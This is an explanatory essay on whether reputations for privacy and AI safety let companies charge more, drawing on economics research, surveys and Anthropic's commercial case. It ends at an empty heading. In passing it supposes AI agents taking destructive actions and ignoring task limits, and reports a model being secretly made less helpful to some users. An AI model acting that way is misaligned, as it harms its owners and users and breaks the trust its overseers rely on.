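# Do reputations for privacy and trust earn a price premium, and could a reputation for AI safety?

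## What a reputation premium is and how it is measured

A reputation premium is the extra money a company can charge because buyers trust it more than its rivals. Suppose two online storage services differ only in price and in their reputation for looking after customers' files. One costs $10 a month, and the other, which has the better reputation, costs $12. If people who know about both still buy the second, the extra $2 is the reputation premium.

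Some companies say a reputation for privacy brings them this kind of reward, and researchers have tested the idea for about two decades with experiments and market data. AI developers now compete for trust too. They publish safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test, restrict or withhold their models. It is not yet known whether customers will pay more because of these commitments.

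Real prices are rarely as easy to compare as those in the storage example. *Putting a price on privacy* (Scholz 2014) describes a broadband service that the American telecoms company AT&T sold for $70 a month to customers who let it monitor their browsing, and for $99 to customers who did not. Scholz puts the mark-up at about 30 percent, which is the difference as a share of the $99 price. Measured from the $70 price, it is 41 percent. Because AT&T sells both plans, the $29 difference is the price of a feature and doesn't measure what the company's name is worth. It is also only an asking price, so it doesn't show that customers were willing to pay it.

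### Prices, valuations and choices

A price premium is the extra a seller can charge over a rival whose product is otherwise equal. Marketing scholars sometimes use the term more strictly. Rao and Bergen (1992), in *Price Premium Variations as a Consequence of Buyers' Lack of Information*, count only the part of the price that exceeds all the seller's economic costs, and use "premium price" for one that is simply high. The distinction matters for privacy and safety because both cost money to provide. If the trusted storage company charges more than its rival but spends the extra $2 per customer on security, it makes no more profit. Rao and Bergen describe some households in India that pay a milk seller more than the market price and warn him that they will go elsewhere if they ever find water in the milk. That extra is a premium in the strict sense because it pays the seller to stay honest.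 Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains that without such a premium, a seller would gain by lowering quality when buyers cannot see it in advance.

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for something, such as better protection of their data. It sets only an upper limit on the premium. A customer might be willing to pay an extra $5 a month for a trustworthy storage company, but if three equally trusted companies compete for her, she will probably pay a much smaller premium.

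Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to give something up, such as data they now keep private. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, found that for privacy it can be very different from willingness to pay. They offered shoppers at a mall near Pittsburgh two kinds of gift card. The $10 card was anonymous, while the researchers would link purchases on the $12 card to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received the $10 card first and could swap it for the $12 card, while others started with the $12 card and could swap the other way. Both groups had the same two options, so if shoppers had settled views about their privacy, the same share of each group should have chosen the $10 card.

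Shoppers' choices depended heavily on which card they started with. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 percent kept it, but only 9.7 percent of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. Among shoppers who started with neither card, 42.2 percent chose the anonymous one when the description sheet listed it first and 26.7 percent when it came second, although this difference is on the edge of statistical significance. The experiment had 349 participants, all women, and only $2 was at stake, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other settings, but the first gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. That gap matters for interpreting other work because most of the earlier studies that Acquisti and colleagues reviewed measured how much money people would accept for their data, while a company hoping to charge for better protection needs to know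 how much they would pay.

Researchers can study stated preference, which is what people say they would choose, or revealed preference, which is what they choose when it costs them money. Revealed preference is usually the better guide, but it is harder to interpret for privacy because people mostly make privacy decisions as a side effect of some larger purchase. Acquisti and colleagues use the example of a pharmacy loyalty card, which gives shoppers a discount and records potentially sensitive purchases. Signing up shows that a shopper likes the deal as a whole, but not how much she minds having her purchases recorded.

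### Other ways a reputation can pay

A trusted company may benefit from its reputation in ways other than a price premium. It may sell to more people at the ordinary price, keep its customers longer, raise money on better terms, or hire more easily.

A good reputation can also bring a firm more customers and keep them longer, even if it doesn't charge more. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, models a market where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use. Better firms end up larger in this model because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. Suppose two services both charge $20 a month, and one loses 4 percent of its customers each month while the other loses 2 percent. The average customer stays 25 months with the first and 50 months with the second, which makes revenue per customer $500 for the first and $1,000 for the second.

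Survey evidence on AI suggests that trust may affect whether people buy more than how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people with greater trust in AI had higher odds of naming some monthly payment for an AI service (an odds ratio of 1.52, where 1 would mean no relation). Among those who named a payment, trust had no significant relation to its size. These are stated preferences, and the survey measured trust in AI generally, not trust in one seller over another.

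A more trusted product does not necessarily attract more users. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude higher and 41 percent put ChatGPT higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of users, and Claude for 7 percent.

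A good reputation may also help a company raise capital more cheaply or hire more easily, but a study of prices will not detect these benefits because they do not come from customers. An executive who says that trust benefits the company could be right about recruitment and still have no evidence of a price premium.

### Quality that buyers can see, and quality they cannot

How much a reputation matters depends on what buyers can find out for themselves. Economists call clothes a search good, because a buyer can inspect them in the shop, and wine an experience good, because a buyer learns its quality by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this class in 1973 (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer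 Specialists*). Car repair is the usual example, because an owner whose car runs again still cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

The mechanic's customer can't tell what they needed. With other credence goods, the buyer can't tell something about the product itself. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, call these label credence goods and give organic food and fairly traded products as examples. An organic carrot may taste the same as any other, so the buyer has to rely on the label to know how the farmer grew it.

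Customers cannot verify most data protection, even after they buy a product. They can read the privacy policy and look through the settings beforehand, but they cannot watch what happens to their files afterwards. Zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers, is an especially clear example, because the answers on the screen are the same whether or not the provider keeps its promise. A leak may eventually expose a careless company, but years without one are weak evidence that a company is careful. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) describes a similar problem on the web, where people struggle to work out how much of their data a website captures or what happens to it.

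AI systems are more mixed, which fits Rao and Bergen's remark that search and experience goods are two ends of a continuum. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) treats the quality of an AI system as something users are unsure of beforehand and observe once they have used it. That seems reasonable for accuracy on everyday tasks, but it fits safety poorly because the failures that matter are rare. Suppose one company's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing files or sending messages) does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, and a rival's agent does so once in 1,000. A customer who runs 500 tasks has a 95 percent chance of seeing no accident with the first agent and a 61 percent chance with the second. So most customers who run that many tasks with the less safe agent will truthfully report that it has caused no accidents.

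Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gave safety features as his example of an attribute that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares machine learning models with aviation software, in that consumers have no direct way to evaluate the safety of either.

### Two meanings of AI safety

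"AI safety" covers both protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else, and buyers have quite different reasons to pay for each. A system that is safe for the buyer does not leak the customer's data, make costly errors, or accidentally delete the company's database. Protecting everyone else means preventing criminal misuse of the model and large-scale accidents. Economists would call the damage from these external harm, because it falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller.

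*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) illustrates the first kind. In its example, several travel agencies put a chatbot on their websites. When the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency is willing to pay the AI developer for additional safety training. Safety has a commercial value here because the AI system's mistakes hurt the firm that buys access to it. Tsoy limits the analysis to such lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. This limit is sensible, but the result therefore doesn't extend to harms that a travel agency would never pay for.

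When the harm falls on other people, a buyer has little selfish reason to pay for safety and can even have a reason to avoid it. A restriction that stops a model from helping people break into computer systems will sometimes block a security engineer's legitimate work, which makes the product worse for her. People do buy fair-trade products for the sake of strangers, so a premium for protecting others is possible in principle. The same fault can also endanger both the buyer and other people. An agent that ignores the limits on its task might damage its owner's files one day and a stranger's the next, so even a selfish buyer has some reason to care about a developer's wider record. Still, evidence that firms pay to avoid leaks does not show that they pay to prevent catastrophes.

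### How researchers measure the premium

Researchers have several methods for putting a figure on trust, and the methods go wrong in different places.

The most direct method is a purchase experiment, in which people spend real money. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes one design. Participants received a fixed sum and bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. The researchers then drew a price at random, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the drawn price and did the task. A participant's best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to her, because a higher bid could make her overpay and a lower one could make her miss a price she would have accepted. To measure a reputation premium, a researcher could auction the same tool this way under two company names and compare the bids.

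The main weakness of experiments is that they direct people's attention. Acquisti and colleagues cite work in which shoppers paid moderately more for better privacy when researchers made the privacy information prominent, but not when they left it in the background. In ordinary shopping, no researcher is there to highlight that information. The stakes in experiments are also usually small, and how a person spends fifty cents may be a poor guide to how a company buys software under a large contract.

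In a choice experiment, which market researchers often call conjoint analysis, people pick between invented products that differ in several ways at once. Zou, who works at the company Profound, showed each respondent six pairs of imaginary AI subscriptions. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. A statistical model then scores each plan by adding points for its features and subtracting points for each dollar of its price, using the point values that best predict people's picks. Dividing a feature's points by the points lost per dollar gives the feature's value in dollars. If a ban on human review added 1.12 points and each dollar subtracted 0.10 (invented figures, chosen to match Zou's result), the ban would be worth $11.20 a month, because a plan with the ban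 that cost $11.20 more would score the same as one without it.

The chief weakness of such a study is that respondents spend no real money, so they can easily say they would spend $11.20 on an imaginary plan. Respondents could also reject both plans, but Zou left that option out of the estimate, so the figure describes how people choose between plans, not how many would pay for either. A subtler problem for studying reputation is that the plan description states that no human will read the conversations. In a real market, customers have to decide whether to believe that, and a company's reputation is supposed to help them decide.

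A hedonic comparison works from actual prices. The researcher collects many products and splits each price into amounts for each feature, with the seller's reputation as one feature among the rest. Here is an invented market for online storage:

| Plan | Storage | Trusted seller | Phone support | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 terabyte | No | No | $10 |
| B | 2 terabytes | No | No | $14 |
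| C | 1 terabyte | Yes | Yes | $16 |
| D | 2 terabytes | Yes | Yes | $20 |

Suppose the researcher has data on storage and trust but not on phone support. The prices of all four plans then fit a formula exactly: $6, plus $4 per terabyte, plus $6 for a trusted seller. The researcher therefore reports a reputation premium of $6. A fifth plan, from a seller without any special reputation, offers 1 terabyte and phone support for $15. Comparing it with plan A shows that phone support adds $5, and comparing it with plan C shows that trust adds $1, so $5 of the reported premium was actually for phone support.

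In general, the estimate equals the true premium plus the value of the unrecorded feature multiplied by how much more often trusted sellers offer it. Here that is $1 + $5 × 1 = $6. If half the comparable plans from ordinary sellers had included support, the researcher would have found $3.50, still far above the true $1. Collecting more plans like the first four would not have helped, and recording phone support would have helped only once some seller offered support without the reputation, or the reputation without support. The same problem is likely to be severe for AI, where a developer with a good name for safety may also have a more capable model. The error can also run the other way. If the trusted developer's model refuses more requests, and buyers dislike that, the comparison will hide a premium that exists.

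A stock-market event study measures how investors, rather than customers, react to news such as a data leak. The researcher compares the change in the company's share price on the day the news came out with the change that would normally be expected. Suppose the company's shares usually move in step with the market. If the market rose 1 percent that day and the shares fell 2 percent, the unexplained loss is 3 percent, or $1.5 billion for a company worth $50 billion. Investors may expect fines, lawsuits, repair costs, departing customers or lower prices, and it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to each because the share price combines them all. The method also works only for listed companies and for news that investors had not already guessed.

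A natural experiment uses a real event that changes one company's reputation and compares demand before and after, usually against a rival's demand to account for other changes in the market. Its great advantage is that it observes real customers making real decisions. But a scandal rarely changes only a company's reputation, because the company may also cut its prices, apologise, or rebuild its security in the same month. The scandal can also affect the rival. Suppose two services have 1,000 customers each, and after a leak 100 people leave the first and 50 of them join the second. The first has shrunk by 10 percent and the second has grown by 5 percent, so a simple comparison gives an effect of 15 percentage points when the true loss was 10. Most of the events that researchers can use are also disasters, so these studies mostly measure what a company loses when people stop trusting it,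 which may be quite different from what it could gain by being trusted more than its rivals.

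## The view that trust earns a premium

Companies with a reputation for privacy or safety often say that it helps them sell. Apple advertises privacy as a reason to buy an iPhone. In *How safe is our data*, an interview on its own website, the networking company Cisco calls building and maintaining trust "a business imperative". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hopes that the market will reward safe AI so strongly that other developers have to make their models safer too.

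All of these companies gain if people believe them, so their statements are weak evidence that a premium exists. Their reasoning is still plausible, because a buyer who expects fewer costly failures from one product has a financial reason to pay more for it.

### What Anthropic tells its customers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commercial case for safety at an Amazon cloud computing conference in June 2024. CIO Dive reported him saying that the company could make its models "safe, secure, reliable", and that this did not conflict with having the best model. He said Anthropic was responsible for preventing its models from making things up, giving away private data or being compromised by attackers. Any of these failures would directly harm a bank or a hospital, so paying to avoid them is in its own interest.

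Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Amodei later found "synergies" between safety research and what companies want to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told him. An executive at the software company Salesforce offered some support for this, telling Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own word, but it shows only that those customers preferred Claude, not that they would pay extra for it.

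Claude did cost considerably more than rival models at the time, but Kahn also reports that most companies would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy, and that Claude had until recently led almost all public tests of coding ability. Customers may therefore have been paying more for better code, just as phone support accounted for most of the apparent trust premium in the online storage example.

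"Trust" has more than one meaning in these accounts. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Customers can check that themselves after a few weeks of use, so they hardly need to rely on the developer's reputation. In an information sheet for business buyers, Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models, next to a training method that it says aligns Claude with "human and business values". A buyer could easily miss that the policy is meant to prevent catastrophes and mostly protects people other than the buyer.

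### How fewer failures could lead to a higher price

A safer model fails less often, so its buyer expects to lose less money and can afford to pay more for it than for a riskier model. Rivals see that safety attracts buyers, so they make their own models safer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bank is choosing between two AI models that are equally good at answering customers' questions about their accounts. The bank estimates that Model A has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a leak of customer data, and Model B has a 0.5 percent chance. A leak would cost the bank $40 million in fines, compensation and lost business. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost, which comes to $800,000 a year with Model A and $200,000 with Model B. So the bank should pay at most $600,000 a year more for Model B. If Model A costs $3 million a year, the developer of Model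 B could charge up to 20 percent more.

A bank that couldn't survive a $40 million loss might pay more than the $600,000 limit, for the same reason people buy insurance. If Model B refuses some legitimate requests, and this costs the bank $200,000 a year in staff time, the limit falls to $400,000. A leak might also cost the bank's customers $10 million that they never recover. Model B would save those customers an average of $150,000 a year, but the bank has no financial reason to pay for that.

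So far, we have assumed that the bank knows how risky each model is. In practice it has to judge from the developer's claims and past record, so the developer's reputation matters. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Model B is as safe as its developer claims, and that otherwise it is no safer than Model A. Then the bank should pay up to $150,000 extra for Model B. If the developer earned enough trust to raise that chance to 75 percent, the bank should pay up to $450,000 extra. The reputation would have added $300,000 to what the developer could charge without any change to the model.

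The developer might not collect the whole premium. In 2024, according to CIO Dive, Amodei said that someone who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service "doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's security". That arrangement helped a young company reach cautious customers, but if Amazon's name is what reassures them, Amazon may be able to keep part of the premium.

### The race to the top

Anthropic calls the process in which rivals copy safer developers a "race to the top". In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company says it wants to inspire a dynamic in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". It also says that building such systems is a collective responsibility, "and the market agrees", but gives no prices or sales figures to support this.

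TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei worried, while still at OpenAI, that market incentives could undermine safety. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* warns that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. The hope is that a developer can change these incentives by being both safe and commercially successful, because careless rivals would then lose customers until they improved.

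In the bank example, the developer of Model A can keep the bank's business by charging $600,000 less than Model B or by making Model A safer. It will improve the model if that is cheaper. Once it has cut the risk of a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent, the bank should pay at most $200,000 extra for Model B, and nothing extra once the two models are equally safe. A successful race to the top would therefore eliminate the premium that started it, because the safer developer could charge more only until its rivals caught up.

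This outcome fits Anthropic's public aims better than an investor's hopes for a lasting price advantage. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei says Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy and wanted others to follow. He also regards the company's safety research as a public good. A company that mainly wanted to charge more than its rivals would have more reason to keep its methods secret.

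Rivals sometimes match each other's improvements, but slowly and unevenly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that unreliable models upset customers, and that when OpenAI or Anthropic fixes such a problem, the other is under pressure to do the same. However, Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. This difference makes sense if complaints drive improvement, because customers notice unreliability in daily use but may never notice that a safety framework is missing.

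Anthropic itself dropped one of its commitments because others did not match it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If the promise to pause had earned Anthropic a large enough premium, its rivals' refusal to copy it would have been a commercial advantage rather than a reason to drop it. But a pause would cost a developer far more than testing for data leaks, and it would mostly protect people who are not customers. Kaplan's explanation is therefore much stronger evidence against a premium for preventing catastrophes than against one for protecting a bank's data.

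### What people say in surveys

Large surveys find that people care about trust, but they contain very little about price. Cisco (2024) surveyed more than 2,600 adults in 12 countries without telling them who was behind the survey. Three-quarters agreed with the statement "I will not purchase from organizations I don't trust with my data". This suggests that a distrusted company would lose sales, but a highly trusted company may still be unable to charge more than one that people trust just enough. Cisco's chief privacy officer says in the same report that privacy has become "a customer requirement". If customers require something from every seller, one seller can't easily charge extra for it.

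Cisco's definition of "Privacy Actives", the people it considers most serious about privacy, includes a reference to price. Of all respondents, 89 percent said they cared about privacy. Of those, 83 percent said they were willing to act, a category that includes the statement "I expect to pay more" alongside statements about spending time and money and about privacy as a factor in buying. Because the 83 percent covers the whole category and comes with no dollar amounts, it doesn't show how many people would pay a given premium. Of the people willing to act, 51 percent said they had already switched providers over data practices, which makes 38 percent of all respondents Privacy Actives. (In its interview, Cisco wrongly says that 51 percent of Privacy Actives have switched. All of them have, by definition.) Self-reported switching is stronger evidence than an opinion, but someone who leaves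 a company over privacy can easily move to one that charges the same or less.

Support for protecting data weakens when people think about the possible drawbacks. Cisco found that 76 percent of respondents favoured data localisation, which means storing personal data in the country where a company collected it. When the question mentioned possible effects on price, service, sustainability and safety, support dropped to 50 percent and opposition rose from 12 to 30 percent. The question named no sum of money, and because it listed several drawbacks together, it is impossible to say how much of the drop was due to price.

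The largest survey on trust in AI has a similar gap. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the study, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund it. Participants responded to statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system… if" and ended with a safeguard. On average across the safeguards, 83 percent agreed at least somewhat. Agreement was 86 percent for a right to opt out of having one's data used and 74 percent for assurance by an independent third party, the least popular safeguard.

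These answers are about AI systems in general, not differences between sellers. If every developer adopted the safeguards, more people might use AI without any developer being able to raise its price. People also seem willing to use AI they don't fully trust. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results in 17 countries with a survey from 2022. Employees' use of AI at work had risen from 54 to 67 percent, while people's willingness to rely on AI systems had fallen in most of the countries.

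### What Anthropic gains by believing in its own safety

Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies' business strategies, has a different explanation of how safety helps a company. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he argues that Anthropic benefits because its leaders and staff believe so strongly that they are the safe ones. He says they think nobody else takes the dangers of AI seriously enough, so they feel justified in making decisions that also happen to help the business.

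His examples come from Anthropic's release of the model Fable 5 in June 2026. The company began keeping all users' data from the model for 30 days, which it said was necessary to stop people getting around its safeguards. It also secretly made the model less helpful to people working on their own advanced language models, but soon withdrew that policy and openly passed their requests to another of its models instead. Thompson expects Anthropic to also restrict other companies' direct access to its models in the name of safety, while selling more products straight to users.

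Thompson also thinks the belief helps Anthropic hire. Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to build extremely powerful AI while seeing themselves as the people careful enough to do it, and he says OpenAI has lost a lot of talent to the company. He compares Anthropic most closely to Apple, which he says has always presented self-serving decisions as doing right by its users, often truthfully.

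None of these gains is a price premium for trust. Better researchers and a more united company could help Anthropic develop better models, and direct sales could give it more control over what it charges. But customers would then be paying more because the product was more capable or because they had fewer alternatives, and neither reason requires them to trust Anthropic. The new data policy could also lower the price some customers would pay. A bank that wants zero data retention has good reason to value Fable 5 less, even if Anthropic's explanation is sincere.

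### What has to be true

Trust can earn a premium only if buyers bear a substantial share of the losses that a safer product prevents, or care enough about strangers to pay to protect them. Buyers must also believe that one seller is safer than another. Even then, the trusted seller can charge more only while its rivals remain less safe and buyers can't get the same protection from someone else, such as a cloud provider.

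Sellers also need to be able to talk about safety without frightening people away, which airlines found so difficult that they stopped trying. According to Fortune (2026), they kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its safety and security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says the bombing finally convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

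Passengers care about surviving a flight, so the airlines' silence about safety suggests that a company can remind people of a danger when it means to reassure them. An AI developer that often warns about the risks of AI may convince a bank that it is more careful than its rivals, but it may also lead the bank to put off buying any model.

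## The view that buyers do not pay for trust

Sceptics think that what people say about trust is a poor guide to what they will pay for it. Most people say in surveys that they are concerned about privacy, yet many hand over their data for a small discount. Customers have even less reason to pay for AI safety, because much of the harm that a careful developer prevents would fall on strangers.

### The privacy paradox

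Since 2007, researchers have called this gap between words and behaviour the privacy paradox. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a survey in which nearly 90 percent of people said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Of those highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address, 87.5 percent had signed up for a loyalty card under their real identity.

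The gap also appears when researchers ask people what they would pay. In a survey by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, respondents gave Gmail's scanning of the content of users' emails an average rating of 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35 percent would pay anything for an email service that didn't do it, and the median amount among them was $15 a year. Of all respondents, 3 percent would pay more than $120 a year, which might support a small specialist company but not a higher price for everyone. These figures reflect what people said they would pay, so the real numbers are probably lower.

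Several writers quoted by Solove conclude that most people don't value privacy very much. James Cooper, a law professor writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, says the real question is "How willing are consumers to swap personal data for other things they value?" He answers that most are "comfortable with the typical bargain" of giving up information for free services. Another law professor, Omri Ben-Shahar, writes that most people "don't mind paying with their data". The economist Caleb Fuller says the reason so many digital firms collect information is that "consumers prefer exchanging information to exchanging money".

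These writers mainly argue against privacy regulation, but Fuller's point also applies to prices. If many people would pay for privacy, companies would have a strong reason to sell it.

People who favour stronger safeguards describe the behaviour in similar terms. The economist Susan Athey, who studied the paradox in an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Stanford News (2017) that people generally don't seem willing to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

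### Why people give their data away

One proposed cause is that the reward is immediate while the harm is distant and uncertain. Hyperbolic discounting is the tendency to give immediate rewards far more weight than later consequences. Suppose a shopper can save $2 by giving a shop her data, and this creates a 1 percent chance that she will lose $500 to fraud two years later. The expected loss is $5, so she should refuse. But suppose she divides every gain or loss by one plus the number of years until it arrives. At the till, the saving feels like $2 and the expected loss feels like $1.67, so she accepts. If a survey had asked her about the same offer a year earlier, the saving would have felt like $1 and the expected loss like $1.25, so she could have sincerely said she would refuse.

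Many people also think their privacy is already protected. In a survey that Solove cites, 75 percent of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. Someone who believes this has no reason to pay more to a seller that offers more privacy, because she thinks she gets the same protection everywhere for free.

Default settings and effort matter too. According to one survey, only 0.5 percent of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing. By contrast, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2020), in *Secrets and Likes*, report that 72 percent of Americans had joined the national Do Not Call list by 2007. Joining took little effort, but it also reduced telemarketing calls, which people noticed and disliked, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to effort.

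### What the behaviour shows

Acquisti and colleagues think that claims about the death of privacy confuse what people want with what they can achieve. Their best example is a group of Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon University, 86 percent of whom showed their date of birth publicly in 2005, but only 22 percent by 2009. Facebook then changed its interface, which made public again some of the information that many users had tried to hide. Anyone who looked only at the profiles after the change might have concluded that these people had stopped caring about privacy.

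In a survey by the Pew Research Center, 86 percent of American adults said they had done something to hide their tracks online. This is good evidence of concern about privacy, but it doesn't show that people will pay for it, because many of the steps, such as clearing cookies or leaving out their name, cost no money.

Solove goes further and denies that there is a paradox. Surveys measure attitudes to privacy in general, while a shopper decides whether to give one piece of data to one shop. In a German experiment, nearly everyone gave an online shop their monthly income and date of birth to save one euro on a DVD, and the researchers concluded that people were unwilling to pay for privacy. Solove objects that the shoppers had only declined to pay extra to keep their income from a shop that had to obey European data protection law. They may have thought, perhaps correctly, that the risk was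 low.

If so, giving data away can be a sign that buyers pay for trust. Solove imagines a customer who tells an online bookshop her favourite book in return for a $1 discount, and points out that a less trusted shop might have to offer her more. Suppose both shops list a book at $20, and the less trusted one has to offer a $3 discount for the same information. The trusted shop then receives $19 and its rival $17. That $2 difference is a price premium, although a researcher who saw only the $1 discount might think the customer cared little about privacy.

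Solove argues convincingly that small transactions don't reveal the value of privacy, but his argument is less encouraging for a company that wants to charge for privacy. He compares privacy with the right to vote, which people can value without voting. A company can't earn a premium from people who value privacy in this way but never buy it. Solove doesn't rely on individual choices to protect privacy, and wants the law to regulate how companies use and transfer data.

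There is also evidence against the idea that people simply lack information. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the MIT experiment, more information about the trade-offs did not make people less likely to act against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information, however, did make them more willing to give up data. A rival might therefore win an honest seller's customers with reassuring words, which cost much less than real protection.

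### Paying to protect strangers

In the studies of the privacy paradox, the person choosing usually bears the risk. An AI accident could mostly hurt people other than the customer, so even a perfectly informed customer might not pay to prevent it.

Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 10,000, which makes it worth $1 million a year to society. A customer who would bear 1 percent of the loss gains $10,000 a year from the measure, and one who would bear none of it gains nothing.

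Customers who do gain from the measure may still refuse to pay for it. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year, and the developer has 100 equally large customers who would each bear 1 percent of the loss. If each paid $5,000 extra, they would cover the cost and all gain. But each would gain even more if only the other 99 paid, because the accident would become less likely for everyone.

One customer's purchase also barely changes what the developer does, because each of the 100 customers provides only 1 percent of its revenue. If the developer's effort on safety responds in proportion, a customer who pays $5,000 extra gets back 1 percent of the $10,000 benefit, or $100 a year, so she has no selfish reason to pay it.

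The argument is weaker if the accident could only come from a customer's own use of the model, because choosing a safer model would give her the full $10,000 benefit whatever other customers did. It is also weaker if customers care about strangers, as some buyers of ethically labelled goods seem to. A customer who cared about everyone's losses as much as her own would count the whole $1 million. Even 1 percent of that is $10,000, so she would pay the $5,000.

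Some customers want fewer restrictions, even when the restrictions protect other people. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which in February 2026 demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The department was an unusual customer, but it punished a developer for the kind of restriction that is supposed to earn trust. According to Abiri, the armed forces kept using Claude even after a government-wide ban, because Claude was too hard to remove from classified systems.

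### What this means for competing developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, accepts that markets can reward safety, but only under demanding conditions. Companies must know how safe their products are, and buyers must learn this too, either before release or from later accidents. Buyers must also be willing to reject riskier products or pay less for them. Finally, a company must care enough about its future dealings with customers and regulators to fear losing its reputation.

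Askell and colleagues think AI developers have weaker incentives to make their products safe than companies in most other industries. Even experts struggle to predict how a neural network will fail, so an overconfident developer may spend too little on safety while believing that its product is safe. Customers could learn which systems are unsafe by waiting for accidents, but that is dangerous if one accident could be catastrophic. Companies may also gain too little from preventing misuse to cover the cost of the safeguards. Askell and colleagues say this is why Microsoft called for a law requiring companies to invest in safeguards for facial recognition. If Microsoft had expected customers to pay enough for these safeguards, it would have had less need for a law.

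Competition can weaken the incentives further if the first company to release a product gains a large advantage. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or cut testing and release it sooner. Here are one developer's profits, with invented figures:

| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests thoroughly | $10 million | $2 million |
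| Developer cuts testing | $12 million | $4 million |

The developer earns $2 million more by cutting testing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut testing and earn $4 million each, although each would have earned $10 million if both had tested thoroughly.

Now suppose customers will pay $3 million less in total for the riskier model when a safer one is available. If its rival tests thoroughly, a developer earns $10 million by also testing thoroughly and $9 million by cutting testing. If its rival cuts testing, the developer still earns more by doing the same, because customers have no safer model to choose. With these figures, it should test thoroughly only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than two-thirds. If customers would pay only $1 million less for the riskier model, cutting testing would always be more profitable. So customers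 may pay a premium for safety, but one too small to change what developers do.

This is why Askell and colleagues want developers to trust each other more and let outsiders see more of their work. They also say their scenario is pessimistic. Being first may not be much of an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. The scenario also assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues don't find plausible, because employees and investors also care about the effects of what the companies build.

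Abiri is less hopeful, and writes that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". His example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after its chief executive had called adverts "a last resort". OpenAI presumably expected to earn more from adverts than it would lose through reduced trust. But adverts can earn money from users who pay nothing, so the decision is weak evidence about what paying customers would spend on a developer they trust.

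### How liability could change the price

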